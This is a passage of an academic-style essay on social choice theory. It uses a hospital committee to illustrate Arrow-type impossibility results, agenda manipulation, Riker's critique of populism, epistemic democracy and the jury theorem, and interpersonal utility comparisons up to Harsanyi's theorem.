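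No collective ranking could produce these choices. If one member ranks A-B-C and another C-B-A, they shortlist both options from every pair, as if all three were equally good, but they leave out B when all three are available. The method treats members equally, respects unanimity and works for every profile. It escapes Arrow's theorem because its choices don't come from a complete and transitive ranking. The doctor, the nurse and the patient each have a different favourite, so their shortlist contains all three rules and doesn't narrow the decision.

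A cleverer method would not do much better, because path independence makes strict victories transitive, though ties need not be. Say that x beats y if the committee chooses only x from the two, and suppose that x beats y and y beats z. If the committee starts with x and y, x wins and then faces z. If it starts with y and z, y wins and then loses to x. Path independence requires both orders to give the same result, so x must beat z.

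If victories are transitive, most of Arrow's proof works again, including the step that extends a group's power from one pair of options to all pairs. Suppose the doctor and nurse are decisive together, as are the nurse and patient. Suppose also that the nurse ranks the options A-B-C, the doctor C-A-B and the patient B-C-A. The doctor and nurse make A beat B, and the nurse and patient make B beat C. By transitivity A beats C, and since only the nurse ranks A above C, she is decisive alone.

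The same argument shows that the people who belong to both of any two decisive groups are decisive on their own. Any two decisive groups must share a member, because otherwise they could demand opposite results. Repeating the argument produces one smallest decisive group, contained in all the others. Each of its members has a veto. If everyone else could make x beat y against her opposition, they would be a decisive group without her, but every decisive group includes her.

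Theorists call the smallest group an oligarchy. Gibbard proved the result in a 1969 essay, assuming at least three options, universal domain, unanimity and independence. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. If the hospital wants to treat its staff equally, the oligarchy has to include the whole committee, and then any single member can prevent one rule from beating another. Adler's Unanimity Rule leads to much the same deadlock, except that its ranking has gaps where this method has ties.

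The hospital could settle for even less consistency and require only that strict victories never form a circle, which ensures that some option is always unbeaten. This allows rules without vetoes, at least when there are few options. Suppose a committee of five requires four votes for one option to beat another. A circle of three victories would need twelve votes. Each member can support at most two of the three victories, since nobody's own ranking is circular, so the committee can supply only ten. With four options, a circle of four victories would need sixteen votes and the committee could supply only fifteen. With five options, a circle of five would need twenty votes and the committee could supply all twenty, so a circle becomes possible. To rule it out, the committee would have to require all five votes for a victory, which gives every member a veto.

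The four-vote rule is also not path independent. Suppose three members rank A-B-C, one ranks B-C-A and one ranks C-A-B. A beats B by four to one and B beats C by four to one, but A leads C by only three to two, which counts as a tie. If the committee considers all three together, only A is unbeaten. If it compares A with B first and eliminates B, C then ties with A.

The rule can also fail to respond when a voter changes their mind, since A and C remain tied whether A leads by three to two or trails by two to three. In 1972 Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that a veto returns in committees of four or more if one changed vote must break a tie, a condition May used in his argument for majority rule. *Impossibility Theorems without Collective Rationality* (1976), by Douglas Blair, Georges Bordes, Jerry Kelly and Suzumura, extended such results to choice functions that are not based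 on a collective ranking.

In practice, vetoes can favour the status quo. When every option ties, the hospital will probably continue its present practice or let the chair decide. If it continues, someone who likes that practice can preserve it just by withholding agreement. For a committee that has to act, I don't think path independence generally justifies this drawback, though it may on questions where acting against even one member's conscience would be a serious wrong.

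### The flying club

A committee that gives up path independence needs someone to set the order of business. Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine had the chance to do this when their flying club was deciding what fleet to offer its members. They wrote in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that the result "cannot be dismissed as accidental".

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* describes how the club narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred before its meeting. Members held strong and conflicting opinions about the remaining options, and they were to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine also had preferences about the fleet. There were too many options to vote on every pair, and in the process Plott and Levine studied, people vote between sets of options.

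The hospital committee example shows why such votes are hard to predict. Suppose the committee first decides whether to use a medical criterion or a lottery, which sets {A, B} against {C}. If everyone votes for the set that contains their favourite, the doctor and the nurse choose {A, B}, and A then beats B. But the nurse might instead vote to avoid A, her least favourite rule, and join the patient in choosing C. The doctor and the patient would each cast the same vote under either approach, so the nurse's vote decides the outcome. If she votes for the set containing her favourite with probability p, the hospital adopts A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.

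Plott and Levine built their theory on this kind of uncertainty. They treated each person's decision rule, by which they meant the person's way of deciding how to vote, as a random variable. If researchers can estimate how common each way of voting is, they can predict which result each agenda is likely to produce. The agenda can change the result even if everyone votes for the set containing their favourite. Starting with {B, C} against {A} leads to B, while starting with {A, C} against {B} leads to C.

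The meeting alone could not show that the agenda mattered, because the club might have chosen the same fleet under any other agenda. In the working paper behind the 1978 article, Levine and Plott (1975) reported several series of experiments alongside the real case, and the experimental results led them to reject accident as an explanation. Their conclusion supports the view that an agenda can influence a committee of real people with firm opinions, but it does not imply that every chair can get whatever she wants.

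The outcome can depend on whether voters look ahead. Suppose the hospital currently uses A, and a chair who favours B plans to propose C first and B afterwards. If members vote for the option they prefer each time, C replaces A and then B replaces C. If they look ahead, they see that adopting C will lead to B, whereas A would survive a later challenge from B. The first vote is then in effect a choice between B and A. The doctor and the patient prefer A, so the chair's plan fails.

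*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) reports that earlier theorists had found agenda setters nearly dictatorial when everyone votes sincerely and much weaker when everyone votes strategically. But those theorists had considered only one type of agenda, and legislatures commonly use others. Allowing all the types found in ordinary parliamentary practice increases the influence of agendas, even over strategic voters.

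Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) go further in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. In their model, an agenda setter makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the policy left in place by the previous votes. Even though the voters are sophisticated and the setter cannot commit to future proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial policy. The result depends on a condition on preferences that they call manipulability. This condition holds when the range of possible policies is rich enough, including in problems of distribution. Outside the model, a real chair may run out of time or face a revolt. Still, a hospital voting among many ways to divide its doses has more reason to worry about its chair than one voting on three fixed rules.

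### Who chooses the conditions

A committee could try to prevent such manipulation by agreeing on conditions before it votes on anything else, but it would then need a way to choose the conditions. Plott (1972), in *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process*, wrote that choosing a rule for choosing a rule has "the flavor of an infinite regress". He distinguished three settings in which the question of how to choose a rule arises: justifying a social decision, advising someone on which type of rule to support, and predicting which types of rule a group is likely to agree on.

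Abramowitz and Mattei's *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) offers a formal language for people's views about how to decide. It defines a decision as a profile, a rule and the outcome the rule gives for that profile. An axiom is anything that divides decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it. This definition covers much more than Arrow's conditions. A quorum requirement is an axiom about the profile, and a demand that the winner belong to a certain party is an axiom about the outcome. An axiom may also link the rule to the profile, as when someone wants the committee to decide unanimously if a certain colleague votes and by majority otherwise.

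In 2023, Schmidtlein and Endriss proposed Voting by Axioms, a procedure for using axioms to make decisions. The committee ranks its axioms by priority, and for each profile, the highest-ranked axiom that leaves only one possible outcome settles the choice. Abramowitz and Mattei show that this can lead to what they call the Decision-Evaluation Paradox, in which the axioms fix an outcome for every profile, yet the rule that always delivers those outcomes violates the axioms.

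A related problem is how to explain a decision honestly. Suppose the hospital uses a familiar compromise between Condorcet and Borda, adopting the Condorcet winner when there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. One week there is no Condorcet winner, and the hospital tells a member who insists on the Borda count that it has used her method. Abramowitz and Mattei consider this deceptive. The hospital wasn't using the Borda count, since with the committee of five it would have adopted A, while the Borda count picks B. The member would have no complaint if she cared only that this week's Borda winner should win.

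They also consider a committee that tries to satisfy as many members' axioms as possible. In the hospital example, suppose one member wants "sickest first" in ordinary weeks and a lottery during epidemics, whatever rule produces these results. A second accepts only a fixed policy of "sickest first", and a third only a fixed policy of lotteries. A fixed policy of "sickest first" would satisfy two members in an ordinary week, and a fixed policy of lotteries would satisfy two in an epidemic. But a hospital that switches between them has neither fixed policy, so it satisfies only the first member. It would do better to use "sickest first" all the time, which satisfies two members in ordinary weeks and one in epidemics. Making the best choice for each week separately produces a worse policy, much as Plott's distinction between a decision and a process would suggest.

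In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei expressly decline to judge which axioms are desirable. If the hospital votes on the axioms, it therefore still needs a rule to combine the voters' views about them. If the doctor, the nurse and the patient rank three axioms in the same pattern as they ranked A, B and C, majority voting will produce a cycle again. Members may also support whichever axiom gives them the result they already want. In the committee of five, the two who favour B have a good reason to oppose pairwise independence, since the Borda count violates it and picks B.

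Voting on the conditions first may still help. If the hospital settles them before it knows what choices will come up, members will find it harder to tell which conditions would help their own side. How much the regress matters also depends on which of Plott's settings applies. A nurse who wants advice on what to support can weigh the conditions herself, and someone predicting what the staff will accept can ask them. The regress is most troublesome when the hospital has to justify its rule to a member who lost the vote on conditions and sees no reason why that vote should bind her. Even if all the members endorsed every one of Arrow's five conditions, they would still have to decide which one to give up.

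## Coleman and Ferejohn on what a vote can show

A hospital that gives up one of Arrow's conditions can still hold a vote and act on the result. The political scientist William Riker accepted this, but in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) he denied that the result shows what the voters as a body want. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that a vote can be evidence about what a group ought to do, in which case its faults as a way of combining preferences may not be fatal.

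### Riker's case against the popular will

Riker used "populism" for the view that what the people want ought to be policy, and that people are free when their wishes are law. He thought it failed "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty", a line that Ingham (2013) quotes in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Populism requires a popular will that voting can discover.
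2. Reasonable voting methods can pick different winners from the same ballots, and nobody can identify the "correct" winner without already using one of the methods.
3. Majority preferences may form a cycle, and then a majority would rather have had something else whichever option wins.
4. Whoever sets the agenda can change a result, and so can voters who misreport their views. The result alone does not show whether anyone did.
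5. Therefore nobody can read a result as the will of the people.

In the committee of five, A (most years gained) wins the head-to-head votes and B (sickest first) wins the Borda count. The hospital can give reasons for preferring one method, but it can't check either winner against a separate record of what the five members collectively want, because it has none.

Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, illustrates manipulation with a university reception that will serve only one drink. Five people from the business school rank beer first and coffee second. Four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. With six drinks on the ballot, coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to 25. The organiser wants alcohol served, so he adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks all four between beer and coffee, the theologians rank them below beer, and beer now wins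 by 61 to 56. If the theologians notice, they can move beer to the bottom of their ballots, and coffee wins again. Someone told only that coffee had won would not know whether the theologians had ranked the original six drinks honestly or had misreported their preferences on the ballot of ten.

Riker still thought elections worth having. On the view he called liberalism, their purpose is to let voters remove officials. An official who fears removal has a reason to avoid oppression and waste, whether or not the election expresses anybody's will. Dowding points out that when Riker called results arbitrary, he meant that they need not reflect voters' true preferences, not that they were random, so a bad official could still be more likely than a good one to lose office.

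### McKelvey's path through the policy space

Riker's argument relies on cycles being common, which he inferred from a result by the political scientist Richard McKelvey about policies that vary in more than one respect.

Suppose the hospital has to set the percentage of doses it reserves for the sickest patients and the percentage of beds it keeps for patients from other districts. The doctor's ideal is 20 and 20, the nurse's is 80 and 20, and the patient's is 50 and 70. Each member prefers whichever policy lies closer to their own ideal when the policies are plotted as points on a graph. The present policy is 50 and 40, and the chair proposes three changes in turn.

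| Policy (doses, beds) | Doctor's distance | Nurse's distance | Patient's distance | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40 | 36 | 36 | 30 | (present policy) |
| 50, 5 | 34 | 34 | 65 | Doctor, nurse |
| 95, 45 | 79 | 29 | 51 | Nurse, patient |
| 5, 90 | 72 | 103 | 49 | Doctor, patient |

Each change wins by two votes to one, yet all three members end up further from their ideals than when they started.

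McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this is the usual situation when people judge policies by their distance from an ideal policy. Unless some policy is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided no two people's preferences coincide locally.

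An unbeaten policy almost never exists in two dimensions. A median line is any line with no more than half the members' ideals on either side of it. If the number of members is odd and the present policy lies off a median line, a majority have ideals on the line or beyond it, and all of them would gain from a small move straight towards it. A policy is therefore unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. The sides of the triangle formed by the doctor's, the nurse's and the patient's ideals are all median lines, but they have no point in common, so any policy can be beaten. In Black's single-peaked case, the options lie along a single line and the median member's ideal is unbeaten.

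The chair has less power than the table suggests. According to Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, she needs to know everyone's preferences, and she needs members who do not look ahead and who will vote for very small improvements. The first change above brings the doctor and the nurse less than three points closer to their ideals, and if they thought that too small a gain to vote for, the chair would have to find another route. Parliamentary procedure in Britain and America also normally puts the status quo into the last vote, so 5 and 90 would have to face 50 and 40, and would lose unanimously.

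Feld and colleagues also use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line, to measure how hard it is to move a group away from the centre. When the yolk is small, a chair needs a long agenda that jumps back and forth across the policy space to reach an extreme result, so reasonable agendas will probably end somewhere central. McKelvey's theorem is therefore good support for Riker's claim that majority preference does not single out one policy, but weaker support for the fear that a vote could produce any outcome.

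Riker's student Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that institutions supply the stability that majority preferences lack. If the hospital votes on doses and beds separately, the median ideal wins on each issue and the policy settles at 50 and 20. The nurse and the patient would both prefer 60 and 26, but a rule against package deals prevents them from proposing it. Riker could accept all of this and reply that the policy depended on that rule as much as on the members.

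### Coleman and Ferejohn's replies

Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (2015) traces Coleman and Ferejohn's reply to Riker back to a 1985 conference at the California Institute of Technology, which the organisers intended partly to celebrate Riker's work. Coleman presented a paper there defending a version of populism against him, and the journal *Ethics* published the result as Coleman and Ferejohn's *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986).

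How much Arrow's theorem matters depends on what justifies a collective procedure. On a proceduralist view, a procedure is justified by the ideals it satisfies, such as equal treatment of voters, regardless of what it decides. Arrow's conditions fit this view naturally, and if they are the right ideals, his theorem is a problem because no procedure satisfies them all. On an epistemic view, a procedure is justified by how reliably it finds an answer that is correct independently of the procedure. A method can fail one of Arrow's conditions and still be fairly reliable, just as a doctor can diagnose well without being perfectly consistent.

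According to Schwartzberg, Coleman and Ferejohn used this second standard to give the populist several replies. One is that a populist need not believe in a popular will on every matter. The doctor, the nurse and the patient may have no common view about how to rank A, B and C, yet agree that nobody should be able to buy a dose. An argument from profiles that produce cycles therefore defeats only a populist who claims to find a popular will on every matter.

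Coleman and Ferejohn also replied that the result of a vote need not constitute the popular will and may only be evidence of it. This makes Riker's second premise much weaker. If two voting methods pick different winners, at least one has picked the wrong winner, but this does not show that neither method is better, just as two thermometers that disagree do not show that the room has no temperature. The disagreement is a reason to ask which method is more accurate.

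Their most important reply concerns what people are doing when they vote. On the epistemic reading, the nurse who ranks B above C is stating a belief about what the hospital ought to do, which could be false, rather than reporting what she wants. A cycle among beliefs is less puzzling than a cycle in a collective will. If the three rules have a correct order, at least one of the three majorities is mistaken, and the committee has weak evidence rather than a meaningless result.

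Dowding's reading of *Liberalism Against Populism* suggests that Riker left himself open to this. Riker first defined the general will as the objectively correct common interest, which citizens can compute if each votes on the common interest alone. He then switched to a conception in which people vote on their preferences, and argued against that one. Dowding allows that these preferences may include views about what is best for society, but they are still preferences, not claims about what is true. So Coleman and Ferejohn's populist holds a position that Riker described but hardly attacked. But this populist has to show that votes are reliable, which Arrow's framework never required.

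Coleman and Ferejohn also questioned whether Riker's liberalism could withstand his own criticism. Ingham, who cites them among earlier critics, tests Riker's liberalism with a rule under which an incumbent loses office only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. Voters can remove officials under this rule, so it meets Riker's requirement as he stated it, but no official would change her behaviour because of it. Ingham also imagines a country where anyone may stand for office but only members of one privileged class do, all with the same unpopular policies. Voters there can remove any official, but her replacement will have the same policies.

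In Riker's defence, Dowding argues that Riker needs only some correlation between governing well and staying in office. This answers the dice objection. But such a correlation exists only if voters can judge officials tolerably well and their judgements affect the result, so the liberal, too, has to treat a vote as evidence of something. An election between an incumbent and one challenger cannot produce a cycle, so it is easier to believe that a vote is evidence when it is about removing an official than when it is about choosing among many policies.

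### Cohen and the jury theorem

The philosopher Joshua Cohen commented on Coleman's paper at the conference and published a companion article, *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986). Schwartzberg reports that Cohen divided the epistemic view into three claims: that there is a standard of correct decisions that does not depend on how people vote, that votes express beliefs about which policies meet that standard, and that people adjust their beliefs during decision-making, partly because other people's beliefs are evidence. Cohen took his own standard from John Rawls. It required equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and a rule that permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. He saw majority judgement as an imperfect procedure for identifying policies that met this standard.

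In 1785 Condorcet had given a reason to trust such a procedure. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance p of choosing correctly, and the voters are independent, meaning that one voter's being right does not change the chance that another is. By the jury theorem, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows if p is above one half, and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

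| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.55 | Majority right if p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If 101 voters each have a 0.55 chance of being correct, we should expect about 55.5 correct votes, and a majority needs 51. The number of correct votes typically varies by about five either way. The majority is wrong only when the number falls short by more than that, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, the expected surplus over half the votes is ten times as large but the typical variation is only about three times as large, so the majority is almost never wrong.

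The 84 per cent is the chance, before the votes are counted, that the majority will be correct. Once they are counted, the chance that the winning option is correct depends on the margin. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is correct by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. If the two options seemed equally likely to be correct beforehand and A wins by 51 to 50, all but one of these factors cancel, and the chance that A is correct is only 55 per cent, the same as if the hospital had asked one person and that person had chosen A. If A wins by 56 to 45, eleven factors remain and the chance is about 90 per cent.

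In one of the best-known claims in the epistemic tradition, Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* that when a vote goes against his opinion, "it proves nothing more than that I made a mistake". Under the jury theorem's assumptions, this claim is too strong for a close vote. A nurse who loses by 51 to 50, and who thinks her own judgement is no better than her colleagues', should put the chance that she was wrong at 55 per cent.

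Condorcet proved the theorem only for two options. List and Goodin extended it to plurality voting among three or more options in *Epistemic Democracy* (2001). Voters then do not have to be right more than half the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance of picking the correct rule out of three and a 30 per cent chance of picking each of the others, the correct rule will almost certainly get the most votes in a large enough electorate.

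### Can a hospital assume any of this about ethics?

Rawls rejected the jury theorem because people who discuss politics influence each other, so their votes are not independent. Suppose the hospital's 101 staff fall into three camps of nearly equal size, each copying its own senior colleague. Any two camps make a majority, so the hospital in effect has three voters, and the majority's reliability drops from 84 per cent to 57 per cent.

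The philosopher David Estlund replied in 1994 that discussion, and even some deference to opinion leaders, need not destroy independence. The theorem concerns whether people's errors are correlated, and people can talk at length without becoming more likely to make the same mistake. Discussion may also make people better judges. If it raised each person's chance of being right from 55 to 65 per cent but left only three camps, the majority would be right 72 per cent of the time, less often than with 101 separate opinions at 55 per cent. With eleven camps it would be right 85 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with the 101. Whether the hospital should hold a meeting before the vote therefore depends on how many distinct opinions would remain afterwards.

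Shared background is harder to deal with than conversation. Medical staff may all have learned the same textbook account of fairness. If there is a one in five chance that this training has misled them, so that each is more likely to be wrong than right, the chance that the majority is right approaches 80 per cent, rather than certainty, as the number of staff grows. A hospital could invite people with different training, but it would not know beforehand whose training was misleading.

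Competence is the most awkward assumption for moral questions because the hospital cannot easily test it. If staff vote on whether a patient has pneumonia, a later scan can show who was right, and after a few hundred cases the hospital will know whether p is above one half. It has no comparable check on whether "sickest first" is fairer than a lottery. The hospital could test whether people recognise obvious wrongs, but someone may do that perfectly and still be biased on harder questions. Healthy staff might consistently underrate what it is like to fear death within the week. In that case a larger electorate would make the wrong answer more likely to win, and the hospital could not tell the biased majority from a wise one.

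Cohen did not think people would judge well under all conditions. He wanted institutions that promote public debate and political information, and citizens who vote on the general will instead of their private preferences. Those conditions make competence more plausible, but they don't establish that p is above one half. According to Schwartzberg, Cohen was already beginning to doubt, as he wrote the article, that democracy was basically about aggregating opinions on an independent standard, and he later developed a theory that gives public discussion a larger role.

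The remaining assumption is that a correct answer exists, which many people doubt in ethics. The doubt may be less damaging than it looks. *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) describes Cohen's theory as one on which what is right is, roughly, whatever ideal democratic agents would agree on. A vote by actual people could then be evidence of what those idealised people would agree on, even if there are no moral facts beyond their agreement. But this theory is close to the one Adler examined and has the same weakness. If idealised people would still disagree about whether the drug should go to the sickest, the question the hospital votes on has no correct answer.

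A hospital's questions probably differ in this respect. Once it has adopted "sickest first", the question of who is sickest has an answer, and there is usually some way to check how well the staff identify the sickest patients. The choice between "sickest first" and a lottery may also have a right answer, but the jury theorem gives reason to think a majority has found it only if someone can explain why these voters are more often right than wrong.

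### Riker's cases

Besides their theoretical argument, Riker and his followers offered historical cases to show that politics is full of cycles and manipulation. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie examined every serious case he could find, including Riker's claim that the American Civil War came about because politicians had arbitrarily changed which issues divided the voters. Mackie concluded that almost every such claim was mistaken and that none should trouble a democrat.

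Dowding considers this the best part of Mackie's book. Critics of Riker's school say it has found only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation in nearly 3,000 years of political history, and Mackie argues that in each one the manipulation either did not happen or is supported by very weak evidence. Mackie also caught Riker in what looks like a plain fallacy, which is to infer from the fact that we sometimes cannot tell whether someone manipulated a vote that we can never tell.

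However, Mackie leaves out Plott and Levine's flying club, where two members set out to influence the choice of fleet through the agenda, because he finds the episode distasteful. Dowding calls that "hardly a good enough reason", since the case is clear and shows how much manipulation depends on one side knowing more than the other. That also weakens another of Mackie's objections, that preferences cannot be as hidden as Riker claimed because manipulators need to know what voters want. A chair may well know things about her committee that nobody could work out from the result.

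Dowding concludes that Mackie has the better argument on the history but not on the theory. Even if nobody manipulates the agenda, people vote among the options on the ballot, which are seldom the ones they would most like. He compares this to shopping. Someone who buys a pint of beer instead of a bottle of champagne shows only that he prefers beer at these prices and on his income, not that he likes it more. Similarly, a nurse's vote for B over A shows what she thinks of two available rules, given how she expects others to vote. Dowding adds that markets are no better in this respect, so Riker's argument is no reason to prefer them to elections.

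Ingham identifies a further problem with Mackie's case against cycles. "Cycle" can mean that a group actually moves from A to B to C and back again, or only that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Majorities can have these preferences without the group moving between options, because a committee may vote only once. Mackie cited laboratory experiments in which committees settled on a decision as proof that the theorems about many dimensions make false predictions. But the experimenters had deliberately given their subjects preferences with no Condorcet winner to see what they would do. The committees' stability is evidence about behaviour, and majorities still preferred something other than what each committee chose.

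The best evidence that cycles are rare comes from surveys. Ingham reports that Michel Regenwetter and colleagues (2006) estimated majority preferences in several real electorates and found no conclusive evidence of a cycle. Those electorates were choosing among a few options, such as candidates. Nobody can run the same test on a legislature dividing a budget, because the possible divisions are practically unlimited, yet McKelvey's theorem gives the most reason to expect cycles in such cases. Riker was therefore probably wrong about typical elections but may have been right about budgets. A hospital voting on three named rules is more like one of these electorates, while a hospital setting several percentages at once is more like a legislature dividing a budget.

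Discussion might help people to agree on what they disagree about, but as Ingham points out, that would not be enough to remove a cycle. The doctor, the nurse and the patient in the table of distances all agree that they are arguing about doses and beds, yet almost every policy still loses to another. To remove the cycle, they would have to agree that only one dimension matters.

Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) tested whether discussion has this effect in an experiment within a deliberative poll. Participants' rankings moved closer to being single-peaked along one dimension. But the rankings had supported a Condorcet winner before discussion began, so there was no cycle to remove. Ingham compares this to testing a treatment on people who do not have the disease. The result is encouraging about discussion's effect on opinions, but to show that discussion removes cycles, researchers would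 have to start with a group that has one.

### Evidence of an answer, or a way to settle the matter

If the hospital treats a vote as evidence, giving every vote equal weight is no longer justified, as Adler observed. Under the jury theorem's assumptions, someone who is right 90 per cent of the time should outweigh ten colleagues who are each right 55 per cent of the time, even if all ten disagree with her. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, raises the worry that this reasoning leads to rule by a wise elite, though he still holds that some of democracy's value comes from applying intelligence to political problems. One answer is that being right does not by itself give anyone authority over others, just as a doctor who knows which treatment would help a patient may not force him to take it.

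Other consequences of the evidential view are easier to accept. The losing side should become less confident, especially after a heavy defeat. The hospital should reopen the question if it learns that everyone relied on the same bad statistics.

If a vote is only a fair way to settle a dispute, the nurse who loses by one vote has no reason to change her mind, but she has as much reason to comply as if she had lost by fifty. On this view, a cycle is a nuisance but not a sign of error. The hospital can use any procedure that its members accept as fair, including a random draw, as long as it fixes the procedure and the agenda before anyone knows whom they will favour.

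Fairness alone does not explain why the hospital should vote, since tossing a coin between A and B also treats everyone equally. But a coin toss takes no account of what people think, and most people would object to that even if they doubted that the majority was likely to be right. Schwartzberg defends a position of this kind, which she calls judgment democracy. She treats votes as judgements and values institutions that help people to judge well, but does not claim that there is an independent standard for the result to match.

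A fair settlement can also leave some people unprotected. Dowding's theologians can lose an honest vote and have nothing to drink, and no voting method reliably detects that this matters more to them than getting a second-choice drink matters to the business school. Dowding concludes that liberals should protect such people with special rights, outside the vote. Nobody can show that the people voting on A, B and C are more often right than wrong, so it is safer for the hospital to present its vote as a settlement. The ballot should then ask which rule each voter could accept if colleagues disagreed, because a nurse may answer that question differently from one about which rule is fairest.

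## Weighing how strongly people hold their moral views

A ballot that ranks A above B looks the same whether the voter thinks A is slightly fairer or B is an outrage. If 51 of a hospital's 100 staff mildly prefer A and the other 49 think it is monstrous, majority rule picks A. Any rule that uses only rankings treats this case the same as one in which the 49 barely care.

A doctor's moral view can be strong in several ways. She may think the moral difference between options A and B is large, she may be confident in her view, or she may feel strongly about it. These don't always go together. For example, she can be certain that A is only slightly fairer than B. Most of the theory concerns the size of the difference and developed from work on welfare, where the numbers describe how well people's lives go.

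### What the scores have to mean

Arrow deliberately left out how strongly people hold their views. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the neoclassical economics of his time. Sen replied in 1970 with a framework that sorts aggregation rules by the information they need. Suppose the doctor, the nurse and the patient score the three rules instead of ranking them, with higher scores being better.

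| Member | A (most years gained) | B (sickest first) | C (lottery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Nurse | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Patient | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 21 | 11 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Majority voting on these opinions produces a cycle, but the scores seem to break it. B has the highest total score. A has the highest minimum score, so its strongest opponent objects to it less than any other option's strongest opponent objects to that option.

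Whether these answers are meaningful depends on how the members' scales relate to each other. If the patient's unit can't be compared with the other members' units, she could have multiplied all her scores by three without changing her opinion. The totals would then be 29 for A, 27 for B and 23 for C, so A would win. If her zero is arbitrary, she could have added two to every score. The order of the totals would stay the same, but B's lowest score would rise to 5 while A's stayed at 4, so the rule based on lowest scores would choose B instead of A.

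Sen turned this into a general test. We first specify which changes to the scores preserve the information in them, then require a rule to give the same collective ranking after any such change.

| What the scores convey | Changes that leave the information intact | A rule that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any order-preserving change, different for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
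| A separate numerical scale for each person | Multiplying and adding, different for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| A common zero | Any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero | Fewest people below zero |
| Comparable levels | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Highest lowest score |
| Comparable units | Multiplying by the same number for everyone, adding what one likes for each | Highest total |
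| Comparable levels and units | The same multiplying and adding for everyone | Both the lowest-score rule and the total |
| All of these, with a common zero | Multiplying by the same number for everyone | Totals that give extra weight to gains at low scores |

A level comparison ranks one person's rating of an option against another's, as when the nurse rates A higher than the patient rates B. A unit comparison measures differences between ratings, as when the gap between A and B is three times as large for the nurse as for the doctor. Utilitarian rules require comparable units because they add up gains and losses, while rules that favour the worst-off person require comparable levels.

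Separate numerical scales are no better than rankings. Independence lets a rule use only people's scores for A and B when it compares those two. If the doctor's scale can't be compared with anyone else's, her scores of 10 for A and 8 for B carry the same information as 2 and 1, or 100 and 0, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. The rule can therefore use only the fact that she ranks A above B, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

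Interpersonal comparisons make it possible for rules to meet all of Arrow's conditions, and further conditions can then narrow the choice. In 1978 Deschamps and Gevers assumed that both levels and units are comparable. They added equal treatment of persons, a requirement that people who are indifferent between all the options should not affect the ranking, and a mild requirement that whoever will be best off anyway should not always get their way. The only types of rule left are the utilitarian total, apart from how it breaks ties, and a version of the worst-off rule that settles ties by looking at the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

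These rules work differently when the scores express moral judgements. The lowest score in a welfare calculation may belong to someone who is poor or dying, whereas the lowest moral score belongs to whoever objects most, even if that person objects to helping the poor. Counting the people with scores below zero suits moral judgements rather well, though it seems crude as a measure of poverty, because many people already distinguish rules they think less than ideal from rules they think wrong. A hospital could therefore pick the rule that the fewest people think wrong, without having to put different people's scores on a common scale.

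Comparisons of how strongly different people hold their moral views still need something to make them true. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends interpersonal comparisons of welfare using Edgeworth's just perceivable increment of happiness as a common unit. On this method, someone who notices finer differences gains more from the same improvement. Applied to moral views, it would let an ethicist who can distinguish forty grades of unfairness outvote several nurses who can distinguish four, and it's hard to see why her training should give her more influence.

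### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi derived numbers from people's attitudes to risk. Suppose the doctor, who ranks A above B above C, thinks that adopting B for certain is as good as an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of C. If we give A the number 1 and C the number 0, B gets 0.8. These numbers, called von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, exist whenever her ranking of risky prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms require that the ranking is complete and transitive, that mixing the same third prospect into two others does not change which is better, and that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

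The theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved has three conditions in its modern form:

- Each person's ranking of prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The collective ranking of prospects obeys them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good collectively, and if it is also better for someone, it is better collectively.

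There are then positive weights wᵢ such that the collective ranking follows the expected value of

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility. Harsanyi's original unanimity condition covered only cases where everyone is indifferent, and he noted that excluding negative weights takes a further postulate.

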